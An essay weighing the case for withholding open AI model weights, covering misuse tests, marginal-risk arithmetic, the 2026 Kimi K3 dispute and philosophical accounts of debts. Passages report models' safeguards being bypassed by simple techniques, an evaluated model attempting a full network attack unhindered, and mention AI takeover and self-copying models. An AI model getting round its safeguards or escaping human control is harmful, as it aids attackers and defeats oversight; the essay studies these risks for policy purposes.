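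That conclusion goes further than the trial's design allows. Every participant had a model, so the trial could compare Beam with Kimi K3 but couldn't measure how much either helps compared with having no model. The two groups would still have had similar scores if both models were very useful. Reflection says laboratory trials are in their early stages. Those would be more informative, particularly if some participants have no model.

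Hong and colleagues cite the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the views that biological misuse is among the most important emerging risks to study and that too little research has tested whether good benchmark scores translate into success in a physical laboratory. Both views still seem right. There is strong evidence that models help beginners with the computer-based part of the work and only weak evidence that they help with the rest. However, the only large laboratory trial used models that are now well out of date.

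### Attacks so far

Nobody has publicly traced a catastrophe to an open-weight model. In October 2026, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* still treated such an event as being in the future, and offered nine predictions about how the first might happen. According to the paper, leading developers and government testers take the possibility seriously, though their concern is not evidence that harm has occurred.

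Attackers have used open models on a smaller scale. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware that queried Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, for commands to run on infected machines. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. A competent hacker could have written those commands without help, and the malware reached the model through a hosting service, so the open weights seem to have added little.

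The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has argued that the absence of serious attacks weakens the case for banning open models. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports his point that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is some evidence for his view, because if the model had made major attacks easy for anyone who downloaded it, some would probably have come to light by then.

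But a month is a short time to plan and carry out a large attack, and victims often take longer than that to notice an intrusion. They also rarely learn which tools the intruder used. When someone misuses a closed model, the company may find the conversation in its records and report it. Z.ai has no such record when an attacker runs GLM-5.3 on a private machine. So even if open and closed models were misused equally, we should expect to hear about less of the misuse of open ones.

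The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence about the risk of rare events. Suppose that releasing a certain model created a 2% chance each year of an attack that killed 100,000 people. The first ten years would most likely pass without an attack, yet the expected toll would be about 2,000 deaths a year. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the real probability, which could be far lower. Requiring proof of harm before restricting any release in effect means being willing to wait for the first attack. But if a frightening possibility were enough evidence, people could object to almost any useful technology.

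### What the developer can no longer do

*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, gives Anthropic as an example of the control a developer keeps over a closed model. The company automatically screens the questions people send to Claude for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, and can shut down accounts. People who download a model can use it without being screened or risking the loss of an account.

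Once weights are released, the remaining safeguard is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests, which is poorly suited to preventing hacking. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, but it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that didn't mention a malicious purpose. A company testing its own software makes the same requests as a criminal preparing to attack it. Refusal training can't distinguish between them, though a developer sometimes can if it knows who its customers are.

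Biology differs slightly because the answers to some questions have few innocent uses. GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biological questions in CAISI's tests than the American models did, and in greater detail, although CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. Better training could make later open models refuse more of these questions, but anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

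The reporters Baptista and Chen describe several layers of protection that Z.ai built for GLM-5.3, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. But Fasano and colleagues say the model came without meaningful safeguards, because simple techniques got past its protections in between 64% and 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Even if Z.ai's screening and monitoring had worked perfectly, they would cover only services that run them, and someone with a private copy of the model can leave them out.

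Researchers are looking for safeguards that survive tampering after weights are released, for instance by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. According to a recent preprint mentioned in *Media Monitor*, no current method withstands every attempt. If one did, the second premise would be much weaker, since the developer would have less need to monitor how people use the model.

People misuse closed models too, but imperfect safeguards on them can still be worth having, because the developer can learn from each failure and fix it for every user at once. This advantage depends on the developer monitoring for misuse. A developer that sells access to anyone and never checks its records has given up much of the control that supposedly justifies keeping the weights private.

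Most people use the largest open models through hosting companies, which could screen requests and ban customers much as Anthropic does, so open weights don't put every user beyond supervision. But a capable attacker can choose a careless host or rent hardware and run a private copy, and the misuse argument is mainly about people that determined.

Another comparison is with open-source software such as Linux, which is fairly secure partly because many people look for its flaws and fix them. Outsiders can study an open model in the same way and publish a safer version. But this works for Linux because its users want the fixes, while a person planning an attack will keep the old version of the model.

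Besides protecting privacy, losing the developer's supervision lets a security team ask questions that a closed model would refuse to answer. *Media Monitor* describes how Hugging Face turned to an open model in July 2026 to analyse a hack by OpenAI's agents, because the company's questions set off the closed models' security filters. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders. This doesn't make the second premise false, but an account of the danger has to subtract the protection that missing controls sometimes provide.

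### Why a release can't be undone

Because a developer can't recall downloaded weights, AISI calls the risk of misuse from dangerous open models "persistent and irreversible". A court could order the developer to take down its copy, and a site like Hugging Face could remove the model, but neither step would delete the copies on private machines in dozens of countries.

This matters most when the developer was wrong about the model's risks. Suppose a company tests a model thoroughly in March and finds nothing alarming. In September an outside team gives it better software tools, and it starts to solve laboratory problems it couldn't solve before. The company can block those uses the same day if the model is closed, but if the weights are public it can only issue a warning, which might also show attackers what to try. Before publishing the weights, the company therefore has to judge both what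 the model can do now and what anyone will manage to do with it later. The reanalysis of the 2025 laboratory trial is a small example of how easily a first reading of the evidence can mislead.

A developer that withholds a model can still release it later, but it can't take back weights it has already released. Delay also does lasting harm, because researchers and patients who might have used the model lose time they can't recover. Still, the irreversibility of release is a good reason to demand more evidence before releasing a model than before withholding one, at least when the possible harm is very large. It doesn't justify withholding the birdsong model, because nobody can describe a disaster that model might cause.

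The danger from a particular set of weights can also change over time. In cybersecurity it should often shrink, because GLM-5.3 becomes less useful to attackers once defenders have fixed the flaws it can find. Some danger will remain, since old hospital equipment and factory controllers may never receive those fixes. Biology has no equivalent of a software update that protects everyone within days, and developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware will let more people run the same weights. The fact that a release can't be undone is therefore a stronger objection to releasing a model that could help make a biological weapon than to releasing one that is good at hacking, although there is currently better evidence that open models are dangerous in hacking.

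## Whether withholding weights prevents the harm

Withholding a dangerous model's weights prevents harm only if attackers can't soon get similar help elsewhere. If a rival is about to publish the weights of a model that writes exploits just as well, a developer that keeps its own weights private may change very little. Anyone who wants developers to withhold weights therefore has to compare what would happen with a release to what would happen without one.

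### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) gave this comparison its standard form. It defines the marginal risk of open models as how much they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already make possible. To estimate it, an analyst first describes the threat, including who would attack and with what resources, and the risk and defences that exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining assumptions.

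Kapoor and colleagues applied this framework to seven published studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They noted, for example, that open models can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that the same information is on the internet. They also rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low. That rating was reasonable in early 2024, but it depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence. It also predates GLM-5.3, so it is weak evidence about the risk now.

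The answer also depends on what a new open model is compared with. A model that looks almost harmless beside last month's open model may look dangerous beside the technology of 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which comparison they use. If each of ten releases raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over the one before, each looks acceptable, but together they add a full percentage point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this build-up, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging open releases only against earlier ones a "slippery slope".

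Last month's model is the right baseline for working out what one more release will change, but not for deciding whether the total danger is tolerable. The US telecommunications agency NTIA, which assessed marginal risk in its 2024 report on open weights, added that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another one.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that publishing a certain model would add 0.2 expected incidents a year, or one serious attack every five years on average. Another developer will publish an equivalent model in five months whatever happens. Withholding the first model then removes only five months of risk:

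0.2 × 5/12 ≈ 0.08 incidents

The value of preventing an expected 0.08 incidents depends on how severe the incident would be. If the attack would expose a shop's customer records, the gain is small compared with what researchers and businesses lose by waiting. If it would kill 100,000 people, withholding the model saves about 8,000 lives in expectation.

A developer also can't know that the wait will be five months. Suppose there is an even chance that a rival publishes in five months or that none does for three years. Withholding would avert 0.08 incidents in the first case and 0.6 in the second, so the expected number is about 0.34, most of it from the possibility of a long wait. This is a good reason for a developer with a really new ability to be more careful than one that is catching up.

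If every developer withheld for three years, they would avert the full 0.6, but no company can achieve that alone. If ten companies have similar models, each can truthfully say that its own release would add little because another company is about to publish. All ten may publish for that reason. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warned that companies could behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes how one defector could lead many companies to relax their precautions at once. The essay *marginal risk is bs* calls this reasoning "anti-cooperative" because companies should be coordinating to avoid unacceptable risks.

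A company that releases its weights makes its rivals more likely to conclude that restraint is pointless, which weakens its claim that it isn't responsible for what they do. It could instead promise to withhold its weights for as long as its rivals withhold theirs. If they refused, it would lose little by having made the offer.

Delaying release prevents more harm if defenders use the extra months. Suppose a rival still publishes its weights after five months, and defenders need those five months with the model to fix enough flaws to halve the later rate of incidents, from 0.2 to 0.1 a year.

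| What defenders do | Incidents averted by withholding |
|---|---|
| Start only when the rival publishes | 0.04 |
| Use private access during the delay, but would have done the same work with public weights | 0.08 |
| Use private access during the delay, and would otherwise never have done the work | 0.28 by two years after the rival's release |

If defenders make no repairs during the delay, the five dangerous months still come, only later, and the gain is half that of the simple case. If they make the repairs during the delay, attackers never have the model while the flaws are unrepaired. Most of the largest figure comes from these repairs, so a developer can attribute the full figure to withholding only if publication wouldn't have prompted the same repairs.

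### The July 2026 dispute

The argument became a public dispute when Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. Moonshot at first offered the model only as a service and within days stopped taking new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to meet demand, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The company had promised to publish the weights by 27 July.

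On 23 July 2026, the British and American governments' testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. On the simulated company network The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, the leading models gained the ability to run code of their choice in about 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 never did. But K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

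K3 was therefore well behind as a hacking tool. It still alarmed Washington because it came close to the best American models in general ability and cost far less. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models to prevent a crippling cyber incident and protect the American lead.

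On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share an open letter against restrictions. The full text is in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reported that 25 companies had signed the letter. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, and by 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including companies and other organisations.

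The signatories say that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced AI without paying the highest prices for every task. They expect competition to lower costs and spread the gains, and they want customers to be able to keep their own data and switch suppliers. They accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that a few closed models would become "single points of failure" that outsiders couldn't inspect. They ask the government to fund shared datasets and computing power, and to avoid premature restrictions.

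Anthropic didn't sign the letter. On 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website that it had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with the letter about access, competition and customer control. He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He thought the tests would have to be global to work and include even the Chinese Communist Party.

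Amodei rejected the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. His main example was biology, where he worried that a capable future model might let people quickly weaponize a pandemic-level virus with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He wanted tests to settle the matter.

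So both sides oppose a ban and disagree mainly over what should happen before a release. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants tests first. Amodei has the stronger position, since nobody can recall the weights once the harm has been demonstrated. But his proposal could restrict open models more than it appears. If a closed model fails a test, its developer might still be able to sell it with stronger filters, while an open model that fails might have to stay private.

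### Who gains from each position

Anthropic sells access to closed models. In May it reached a valuation of $965 billion, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the leading closed labs, "already a duopoly" by revenue, wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors. Amodei conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

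The signatories have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models. Replit, which builds coding products on other companies' models, told Forlini that Chinese models put welcome pressure on prices. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggests that a company's source of income helps predict its position, though Google and OpenAI signed and they sell mostly closed models. Forlini thinks OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had recently described a world dominated by open weights as a "dystopian hellscape", so the company's signature may not reflect a settled view.

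Giving away K3 may also suit Moonshot, because other companies can then supply the computing power it lacks. These interests are good reasons to check each side's factual claims against independent tests, but we can't infer from them whether a particular release would help attackers more than defenders.

### Attackers and defenders

The best real example of a delay that defenders used began in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. It ended in August, when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which nearly matches Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own tests. The delay lasted about four months, close to the five in the worked example.

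Finding flaws proved easier than fixing them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14%. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, and that some maintainers asked the company to slow down its reports. The 75 fixes were an early count, so many more probably followed. Still, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches suspicious and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details.

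Mozilla, which has paid staff, fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing the model. A few months' delay in releasing the weights therefore helps a browser maker much more than it helps a volunteer with a backlog of bug reports. Paying volunteers to fix flaws might improve security as much as withholding the weights for another month.

About 50 organisations were partners in the project at that stage, and the letter's signatories could fairly ask about everyone else. When closed models blocked Hugging Face's questions about the July break-in, the company used GLM-5.2 instead. Running that model on its own machines also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data there. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises defenders to have a model they can run themselves ready before an attack.

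This is good evidence that defenders need some capable model they control. It doesn't show that they need public weights for the most capable models, since GLM-5.2 was well behind the leading models and was still good enough. A developer could also give trusted defenders a version of its model with fewer restrictions. But someone would have to decide whom to trust, and a small hospital's only computer technician might never be approved.

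Attackers have a clearer advantage in biology, where no quick update can protect everyone. Even if every laboratory had the same model, some steps in testing, making and distributing a vaccine would take just as long. If a model ever enables an amateur to make a pandemic virus, a few months' delay will do little to prepare the world unless governments use the time for measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

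### Two estimates of what is at stake

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 essay, estimates that open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. The estimate is relative to a world with no such open models and strong safeguards on closed ones. Most of these deaths would come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the essay says killed around 30 million people.

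The essay puts that added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". But 0.1% of 30 million deaths is only 30,000, so the total depends heavily on how far the chance exceeds 0.1% and on the possibility of even worse pandemics. The total also applies only if nobody releases such a model. If a rival would publish one in five months anyway, a single developer withholding its weights would avert 5/12 of a year's deaths, or about 42,000.

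The essay concludes that these releases probably do more good than harm. It values the expected deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. But open weights also help outside researchers study how to keep AI under human control, and make the public more aware of what AI can do. The essay puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, so even a small reduction in that risk could outweigh the deaths. It still does not advocate release, which it calls "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, but it also advises people worried about takeover not to campaign against release. It expects open weights to become harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help.

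That conclusion depends on how much safety research uses the largest open models. One commenter replied that researchers had barely touched DeepSeek's biggest models and mostly worked with small ones, which become dangerous later than large ones do. If so, developers could publish small models, withhold the largest and preserve most of the research benefit. The essay itself says that the research benefit of open weights would shrink if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

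Scott Alexander takes a similarly neutral position for a different reason in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). He expects attackers to misuse open models and governments to react strongly after the first small disaster, so he sees little point in spending political effort on a ban now. He notes that the median death toll in the non-state bioterrorism incidents Wikipedia lists is zero. He reasons that AI will make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that an attack that kills two people will be enough to bring in restrictions.

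Alexander gives the strongest counterargument himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt a small attack before models make a catastrophic one possible. He thinks hacking will get people's attention anyway. But restrictions imposed after a small attack apply only to later models. If developers have already released a more dangerous model, attackers will still have it. His approach works much better for hacking, where society can survive the first few attacks and repair the flaws, than for a contagious virus.

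### What one country can do

The best open-weight models are Chinese, which limits what American restrictions can achieve. If the United States banned open releases by its own companies, attackers could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro. If China alone banned them, attackers would have to use a model like Amazon's Ergo, which was 84 days further behind on Raschka's index in early December. At 0.2 incidents a year, that delay would avert about 0.05 incidents.

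Banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do even less to stop attackers because, as Amodei wrote, "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." By mid-November 2026, the administration was considering a milder rule requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, and it had not restricted the Chinese developers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Disclosure might reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers, but criminals won't report their use.

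Governments have more influence before anyone publishes the weights. Amodei proposes measures on chips and distillation to slow the training of powerful models in China. Khawam (2026) also thinks export controls can help only at the right chokepoints, in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. But slower training only postpones the danger, and a few rival developers with enough chips can undo much of the benefit.

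Beijing could stop the releases itself. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that Chinese officials didn't see an unacceptable risk in DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Open releases bring Chinese companies attention and investment, and challenge the high prices of their American rivals. Webster notes that Xi Jinping, in a July speech, called for security and controllability as well as openness, and thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests could change how Beijing weighs these goals. An agreement between China and the United States seems most plausible if it covers only the most dangerous biological capabilities, since a pandemic would threaten both countries.

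### Power in few hands

Withholding weights has a drawback that a count of attacks leaves out. If only a few companies control the best models, they decide what everyone else can use AI for. Kapoor and colleagues warn that developers of closed models alone decide what behaviour is acceptable, while open models let others make different choices. Alexander compares the futures with and without open models to those of "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs".

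Governments can use this control as well. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Khawam reports that Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone. They stayed off for nearly three weeks. A laboratory in Brazil that relied on Fable 5 would have had to stop work, but it could have continued if it had already downloaded the model's weights.

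Withholding weights can also protect people from the state. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February after the two fought over whether the Pentagon could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. A company can refuse such uses only while it controls the model, because any government can run public weights for surveillance without the company's permission.

Open weights also leave much of the power with the companies that already hold it. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights will reduce concentration among the companies that supply chips and computing power, and Webster estimates that the hardware needed to run the most capable models at full capacity costs millions of dollars. Even so, a good open model gives customers an alternative if a closed company raises its prices or cuts them off. An open model six months behind the leading one would probably protect customers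 almost as well as open weights for the leading model, and with less risk of misuse.

But this protection disappears if every developer withholds everything for years, the arrangement that averts the most incidents in the worked example. People who want a long, coordinated pause on open releases therefore need a plan to stop the companies and governments in charge of it from abusing their position. This is much less of a concern when a single company keeps one dangerous model private for a few months.

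### When the misuse argument is strong

The misuse argument for withholding weights is strong when a model would give attackers a serious ability that no open model has, and no rival is close to releasing one that has it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive checks for open releases that exceed the best closed models. This could miss a large danger because the relevant comparison is with other open models. An open model that only equals a well-guarded closed one may still be the first with its abilities that criminals can use freely.

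The developer must also guard the model it withholds. If it sells access to anyone who pays, ignores suspicious requests or lets a foreign spy agency steal the weights, withholding them blocks honest researchers but not attackers. The harm must also be large enough to justify the delay, or the delay must give defenders time to reduce the harm.

A company with the first model that can guide an amateur through making a contagious virus would meet the first of these conditions and probably the last. It should withhold the weights even if it expects a rival to publish in five months, because the rival might change its mind and even a small chance of preventing a pandemic is worth a great deal. Attackers can already download GLM-5.3, so a company whose new model is no better at hacking and no more dangerous in any other way has almost no case for withholding the weights on these grounds.

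A model that is a few months ahead of the best open model at hacking falls between these two cases. The argument for withholding its weights depends mostly on whether anyone will spend those months repairing software.

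## When a debt is dangerous to repay in kind

Suppose a developer owes the public a model's weights, but publishing them could help someone kill thousands of people. Most people would say the developer should keep the weights private. It is less obvious whether the developer then owes the public something else or nothing at all.

### The madman's weapons

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates raises an early version of this problem. Cephalus has suggested that justice means telling the truth and giving back what one has received. Socrates asks whether someone who accepted weapons from a sane friend should return them if the friend goes mad and demands them back. Cephalus agrees that this would be wrong, so his definition fails. According to a note in the edition hosted by Contextus, banks were so rare that returning a deposit was the typical ancient example of just conduct. Socrates had therefore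 found an exception to one of the clearest duties his listeners knew.

The story shows that paying a real debt can be wrong, but it is a poor match for open weights. The man in the story has one creditor, who is also the dangerous person, while an AI developer would have millions of creditors, nearly all of them harmless. A retired teacher who wrote dozens of Wikipedia articles about beetles could fairly object to being denied the weights because of what a stranger might do with them. But an attack might kill her too, so withholding the weights also protects her, and she might prefer it.

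The man can also wait until his friend recovers before returning the weapons, whereas a developer can't restrict published weights to sane people. He gains nothing by storing the weapons, while a company that withholds a model can still sell access to it. If he had rented the weapons to his neighbours during his friend's illness, the friend could reasonably ask for the rent.

### Duties that give way

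In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, the philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) explains how a real duty can be outweighed by another. He imagines that you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by not turning up. You should break the promise. Ross thinks Kant was wrong to allow no exceptions to duties like promise-keeping. But he also rejects G. E. Moore's view that our only duty is to produce as much good as possible. If keeping a promise and helping a stranger would do equal good, Moore's view gives you no reason to prefer either, but Ross is sure you should keep the promise.

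The presumptive duties relevant to this dispute are what Ross calls "prima facie" duties. He apologises for the phrase because it suggests a first impression that may be false, whereas he means something real about the situation. His list includes duties to keep promises, make up for past wrongs, return services, distribute happiness fairly, help others, improve oneself and avoid injuring people.

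The reciprocity claim fits best under the duty to return services, though a company that took work unlawfully would also have to make up for that wrong. The misuse argument rests on the duty not to injure people, which Ross considers stricter than the duty to help them. A defender of release could object that the developer injures nobody, because someone else carries out the attack. That objection is fair for a kitchen knife, which has many uses and rarely kills, but much less convincing for a model that the developer knows would make mass killing easier. Even the weaker duty to help people would outweigh most debts when thousands of lives are at stake.

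Ross offers no formula for weighing duties. He compares the judgement to deciding how beautiful a poem is overall, and says we can reach a considered opinion but never certainty. Two people could therefore accept both duties, agree on all the test results and still disagree about whether to release a particular model.

He also thinks that we still recognise the duty to keep a promise even when we are right to break it. A debt may therefore still require something of the debtor after a danger has outweighed it, which would not follow if the only argument for open weights were their good effects.

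### A cabin and a dock

Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, describes a hiker caught in a mountain blizzard who smashes the window of a locked cabin and spends three days inside, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture for warmth. Feinberg thinks the hiker is clearly justified, and just as clearly owes the owner for the food, the window and the furniture. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Judith Thomson, who says we infringe a right when we act against it and violate it only when we do so wrongly. The hiker infringes the owner's right without violating it, and owes compensation "for the same reason one must repay a debt".

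An American court had reached a similar result in a case about a real storm. In November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when the wind rose to 50 miles an hour and no tug would come. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced each rope as it wore through, sometimes with a thicker one, while the waves threw the hull against the dock and did $500 of damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910), a majority of the Supreme Court of Minnesota found that the crew had shown good judgement, but that the shipowner still had to pay because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. The majority added that a starving man may take food without guilt, but should pay for it once he can.

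Two judges disagreed. Justice Lewis argued that if the crew had taken proper care, the damage was an unavoidable accident, and that anyone who rents out a dock accepts the risk of storms. An AI company could similarly argue that people who post their work publicly accept the risk that someone will profit from it, and that a company that behaves responsibly has done nothing it needs to pay for. That argument depends on whether people could have foreseen the risk. Dock owners know about storms, but someone who answered programming questions in 2012 had little reason to expect ChatGPT.

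The shipowner in the dock case was saving its own ship, whereas a developer that withholds a dangerous model is mainly protecting other people, which strengthens the developer's position. The majority notes that when the state takes private property out of public necessity, it must pay the owner, so the public bears the cost. If withholding weights protects everyone, perhaps everyone should accept the loss. This argument works well for a developer that locks a dangerous model away and earns nothing from it. But a developer that keeps selling access is also protecting its own sales, so the argument that it owes compensation is stronger.

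If the debt is real, it matters little that the public never had the weights and so doesn't lose them as the cabin's owner loses a chair. A plumber whose customer doesn't pay never had the money either, but is still owed it.

Feinberg's treatment of self-defence helps when some creditors are harmless and others are dangerous. Someone who kills an attacker to survive owes the attacker's heirs nothing. But suppose the attacker is driving a tank with a child tied to the front, and the only way to survive is to blow up the tank. Feinberg thinks the survivor may do so but then has a strong obligation to the child's parents. Similarly, the teacher who wrote about beetles has a complaint about being denied a download, but a would-be poisoner does not.

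If developers owe the public a model's weights, but the danger justifies withholding them, they owe the public something else instead. Both conditions are hard to meet, because fair play gives little support to a general duty to publish weights, and the risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold them only when a model would give attackers a serious new ability. If there is a debt but little danger, the developer should publish the weights and can't insist on a substitute.

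### If release was never permissible

In *The Republic*, Polemarchus agrees that returning gold to a friend doesn't repay a debt if the gold would harm the friend. A critic of open weights can argue similarly that nobody can owe an act that would be wrong. On this view, the developer of a dangerous model never owed the public its weights, and so doesn't owe a substitute for them. Likewise, someone who promises to help rob a shop and then backs out doesn't owe the other robbers compensation.

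Feinberg considers the objection that the cabin owner's right, fully spelled out, might have an exception for emergencies, in which case the hiker infringed nothing. He answers that the owner could then expect only sympathy or charity, yet almost everyone thinks the hiker owes compensation. This reply is persuasive for the cabin but less so for AI models, because people have much weaker intuitions about what developers owe.

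A better answer is that the reciprocity claim, unlike the promise to rob the shop, rests on a benefit the developer has already received. Suppose a merchant borrows money and agrees to repay it in ivory, and the government then bans the sale of ivory. The lender can no longer demand ivory, but the merchant should still repay the loan in some other form. If releasing the weights was never permissible, the weights were never the fitting return, but developers may still owe a fair return of some other kind.

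The objection changes how much a developer has to provide. A substitute for weights should give people something close to what the weights would have given them. But if the weights were never due, the developer owes only a fair return for the public material it used, and money might be enough.

### When the debtor judges the danger

We should be suspicious when a debtor says repayment would be dangerous. A company that sells a closed model usually earns more by keeping the weights private, and the lack of certainty in Ross's account lets it decide in its own favour. The hiker had to decide alone because there was nobody to ask, but a developer can let outsiders test a model for weeks before deciding, so it has little excuse for being the only judge.

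This objection concerns who should decide, and the danger may still be real. Nobody can recall published weights, so the developer should keep them private while others assess the danger. But the developer should have to supply the evidence, because it controls the model and the test results. CAISI and AISI, the American and British testing centres, already do much of the technical work this would require.

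Requiring a substitute would also reduce the company's temptation to exaggerate its model's danger. If withholding a model cancels the debt, a company can save a great deal by calling the model dangerous. It saves much less if it has to give the public something of similar value instead. This practical reason for requiring a substitute should appeal even to people who aren't sure that Feinberg is right about compensation.

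### The bird flu papers

In 2011 an outside board had to judge whether publicly funded research was too dangerous to publish. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, in Wisconsin, and Ron Fouchier, in the Netherlands, had submitted papers to *Nature* and *Science* on their H5N1 bird flu research, which the US National Institutes of Health had funded. The virus rarely infected people and hardly ever spread between them, but it killed about 60% of those who caught it. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how the scientists altered it to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for people. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent for withholding the results of a publicly funded project at that stage because others might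 misuse them.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice, though the board had no legal power to stop publication. In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general findings without the methods. The government agreed and began planning a secure way to share the methods with people who had a legitimate need for them. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements.

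The dispute involved reciprocity because the scientists had received their virus samples from a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), to which affected countries sent viruses. Medical Xpress (2011) reported concern that researchers who needed the details, particularly in Asia, would not get them. Keiji Fukuda of the WHO also feared that apparent censorship could damage a new agreement on sharing flu viruses. The countries that supplied the viruses might reasonably have asked why they should continue if others withheld the results.

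Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause this kind of experiment. In February a WHO meeting in Geneva unexpectedly favoured publishing both papers in full, as Butler reported in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. According to the National Academies, the WHO wanted biosecurity and communication problems dealt with first. At the end of March the NSABB reversed its advice, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of one paper and 12–6 to publish a revised version of Fouchier's.

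NSABB (2012) argued that knowing the mutations could help countries watch for dangerous strains, and that international cooperation on pandemics depended on sharing information freely. The board also found that the revised papers didn't seem to contain anything that would immediately enable misuse (statement quoted in Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, *NSABB Policy Update*, 2012). The journals published the papers in May and June (CIDRAP, *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*).

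This is close to how a presumptive duty should work. Public funding was a good reason to publish but not a decisive one, and the papers came out about six months late, once most of the board thought the benefits outweighed the danger. If the journals had published first and the board had become alarmed later, nobody could have withdrawn the methods.

The episode is less reassuring about outside judges. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* describes a leaked letter from Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. He accused government officials of choosing the meeting's agenda and speakers to get the board to change its mind. If he was right, the government that had paid for the research also influenced the judgement of its danger. In 2013 the US health department adopted a framework that required a review above the level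 of the funding agency, which Epstein says was meant to reduce conflicts of interest. A similar review of AI models would have to be independent of the companies and of any ministry whose job is to promote them.

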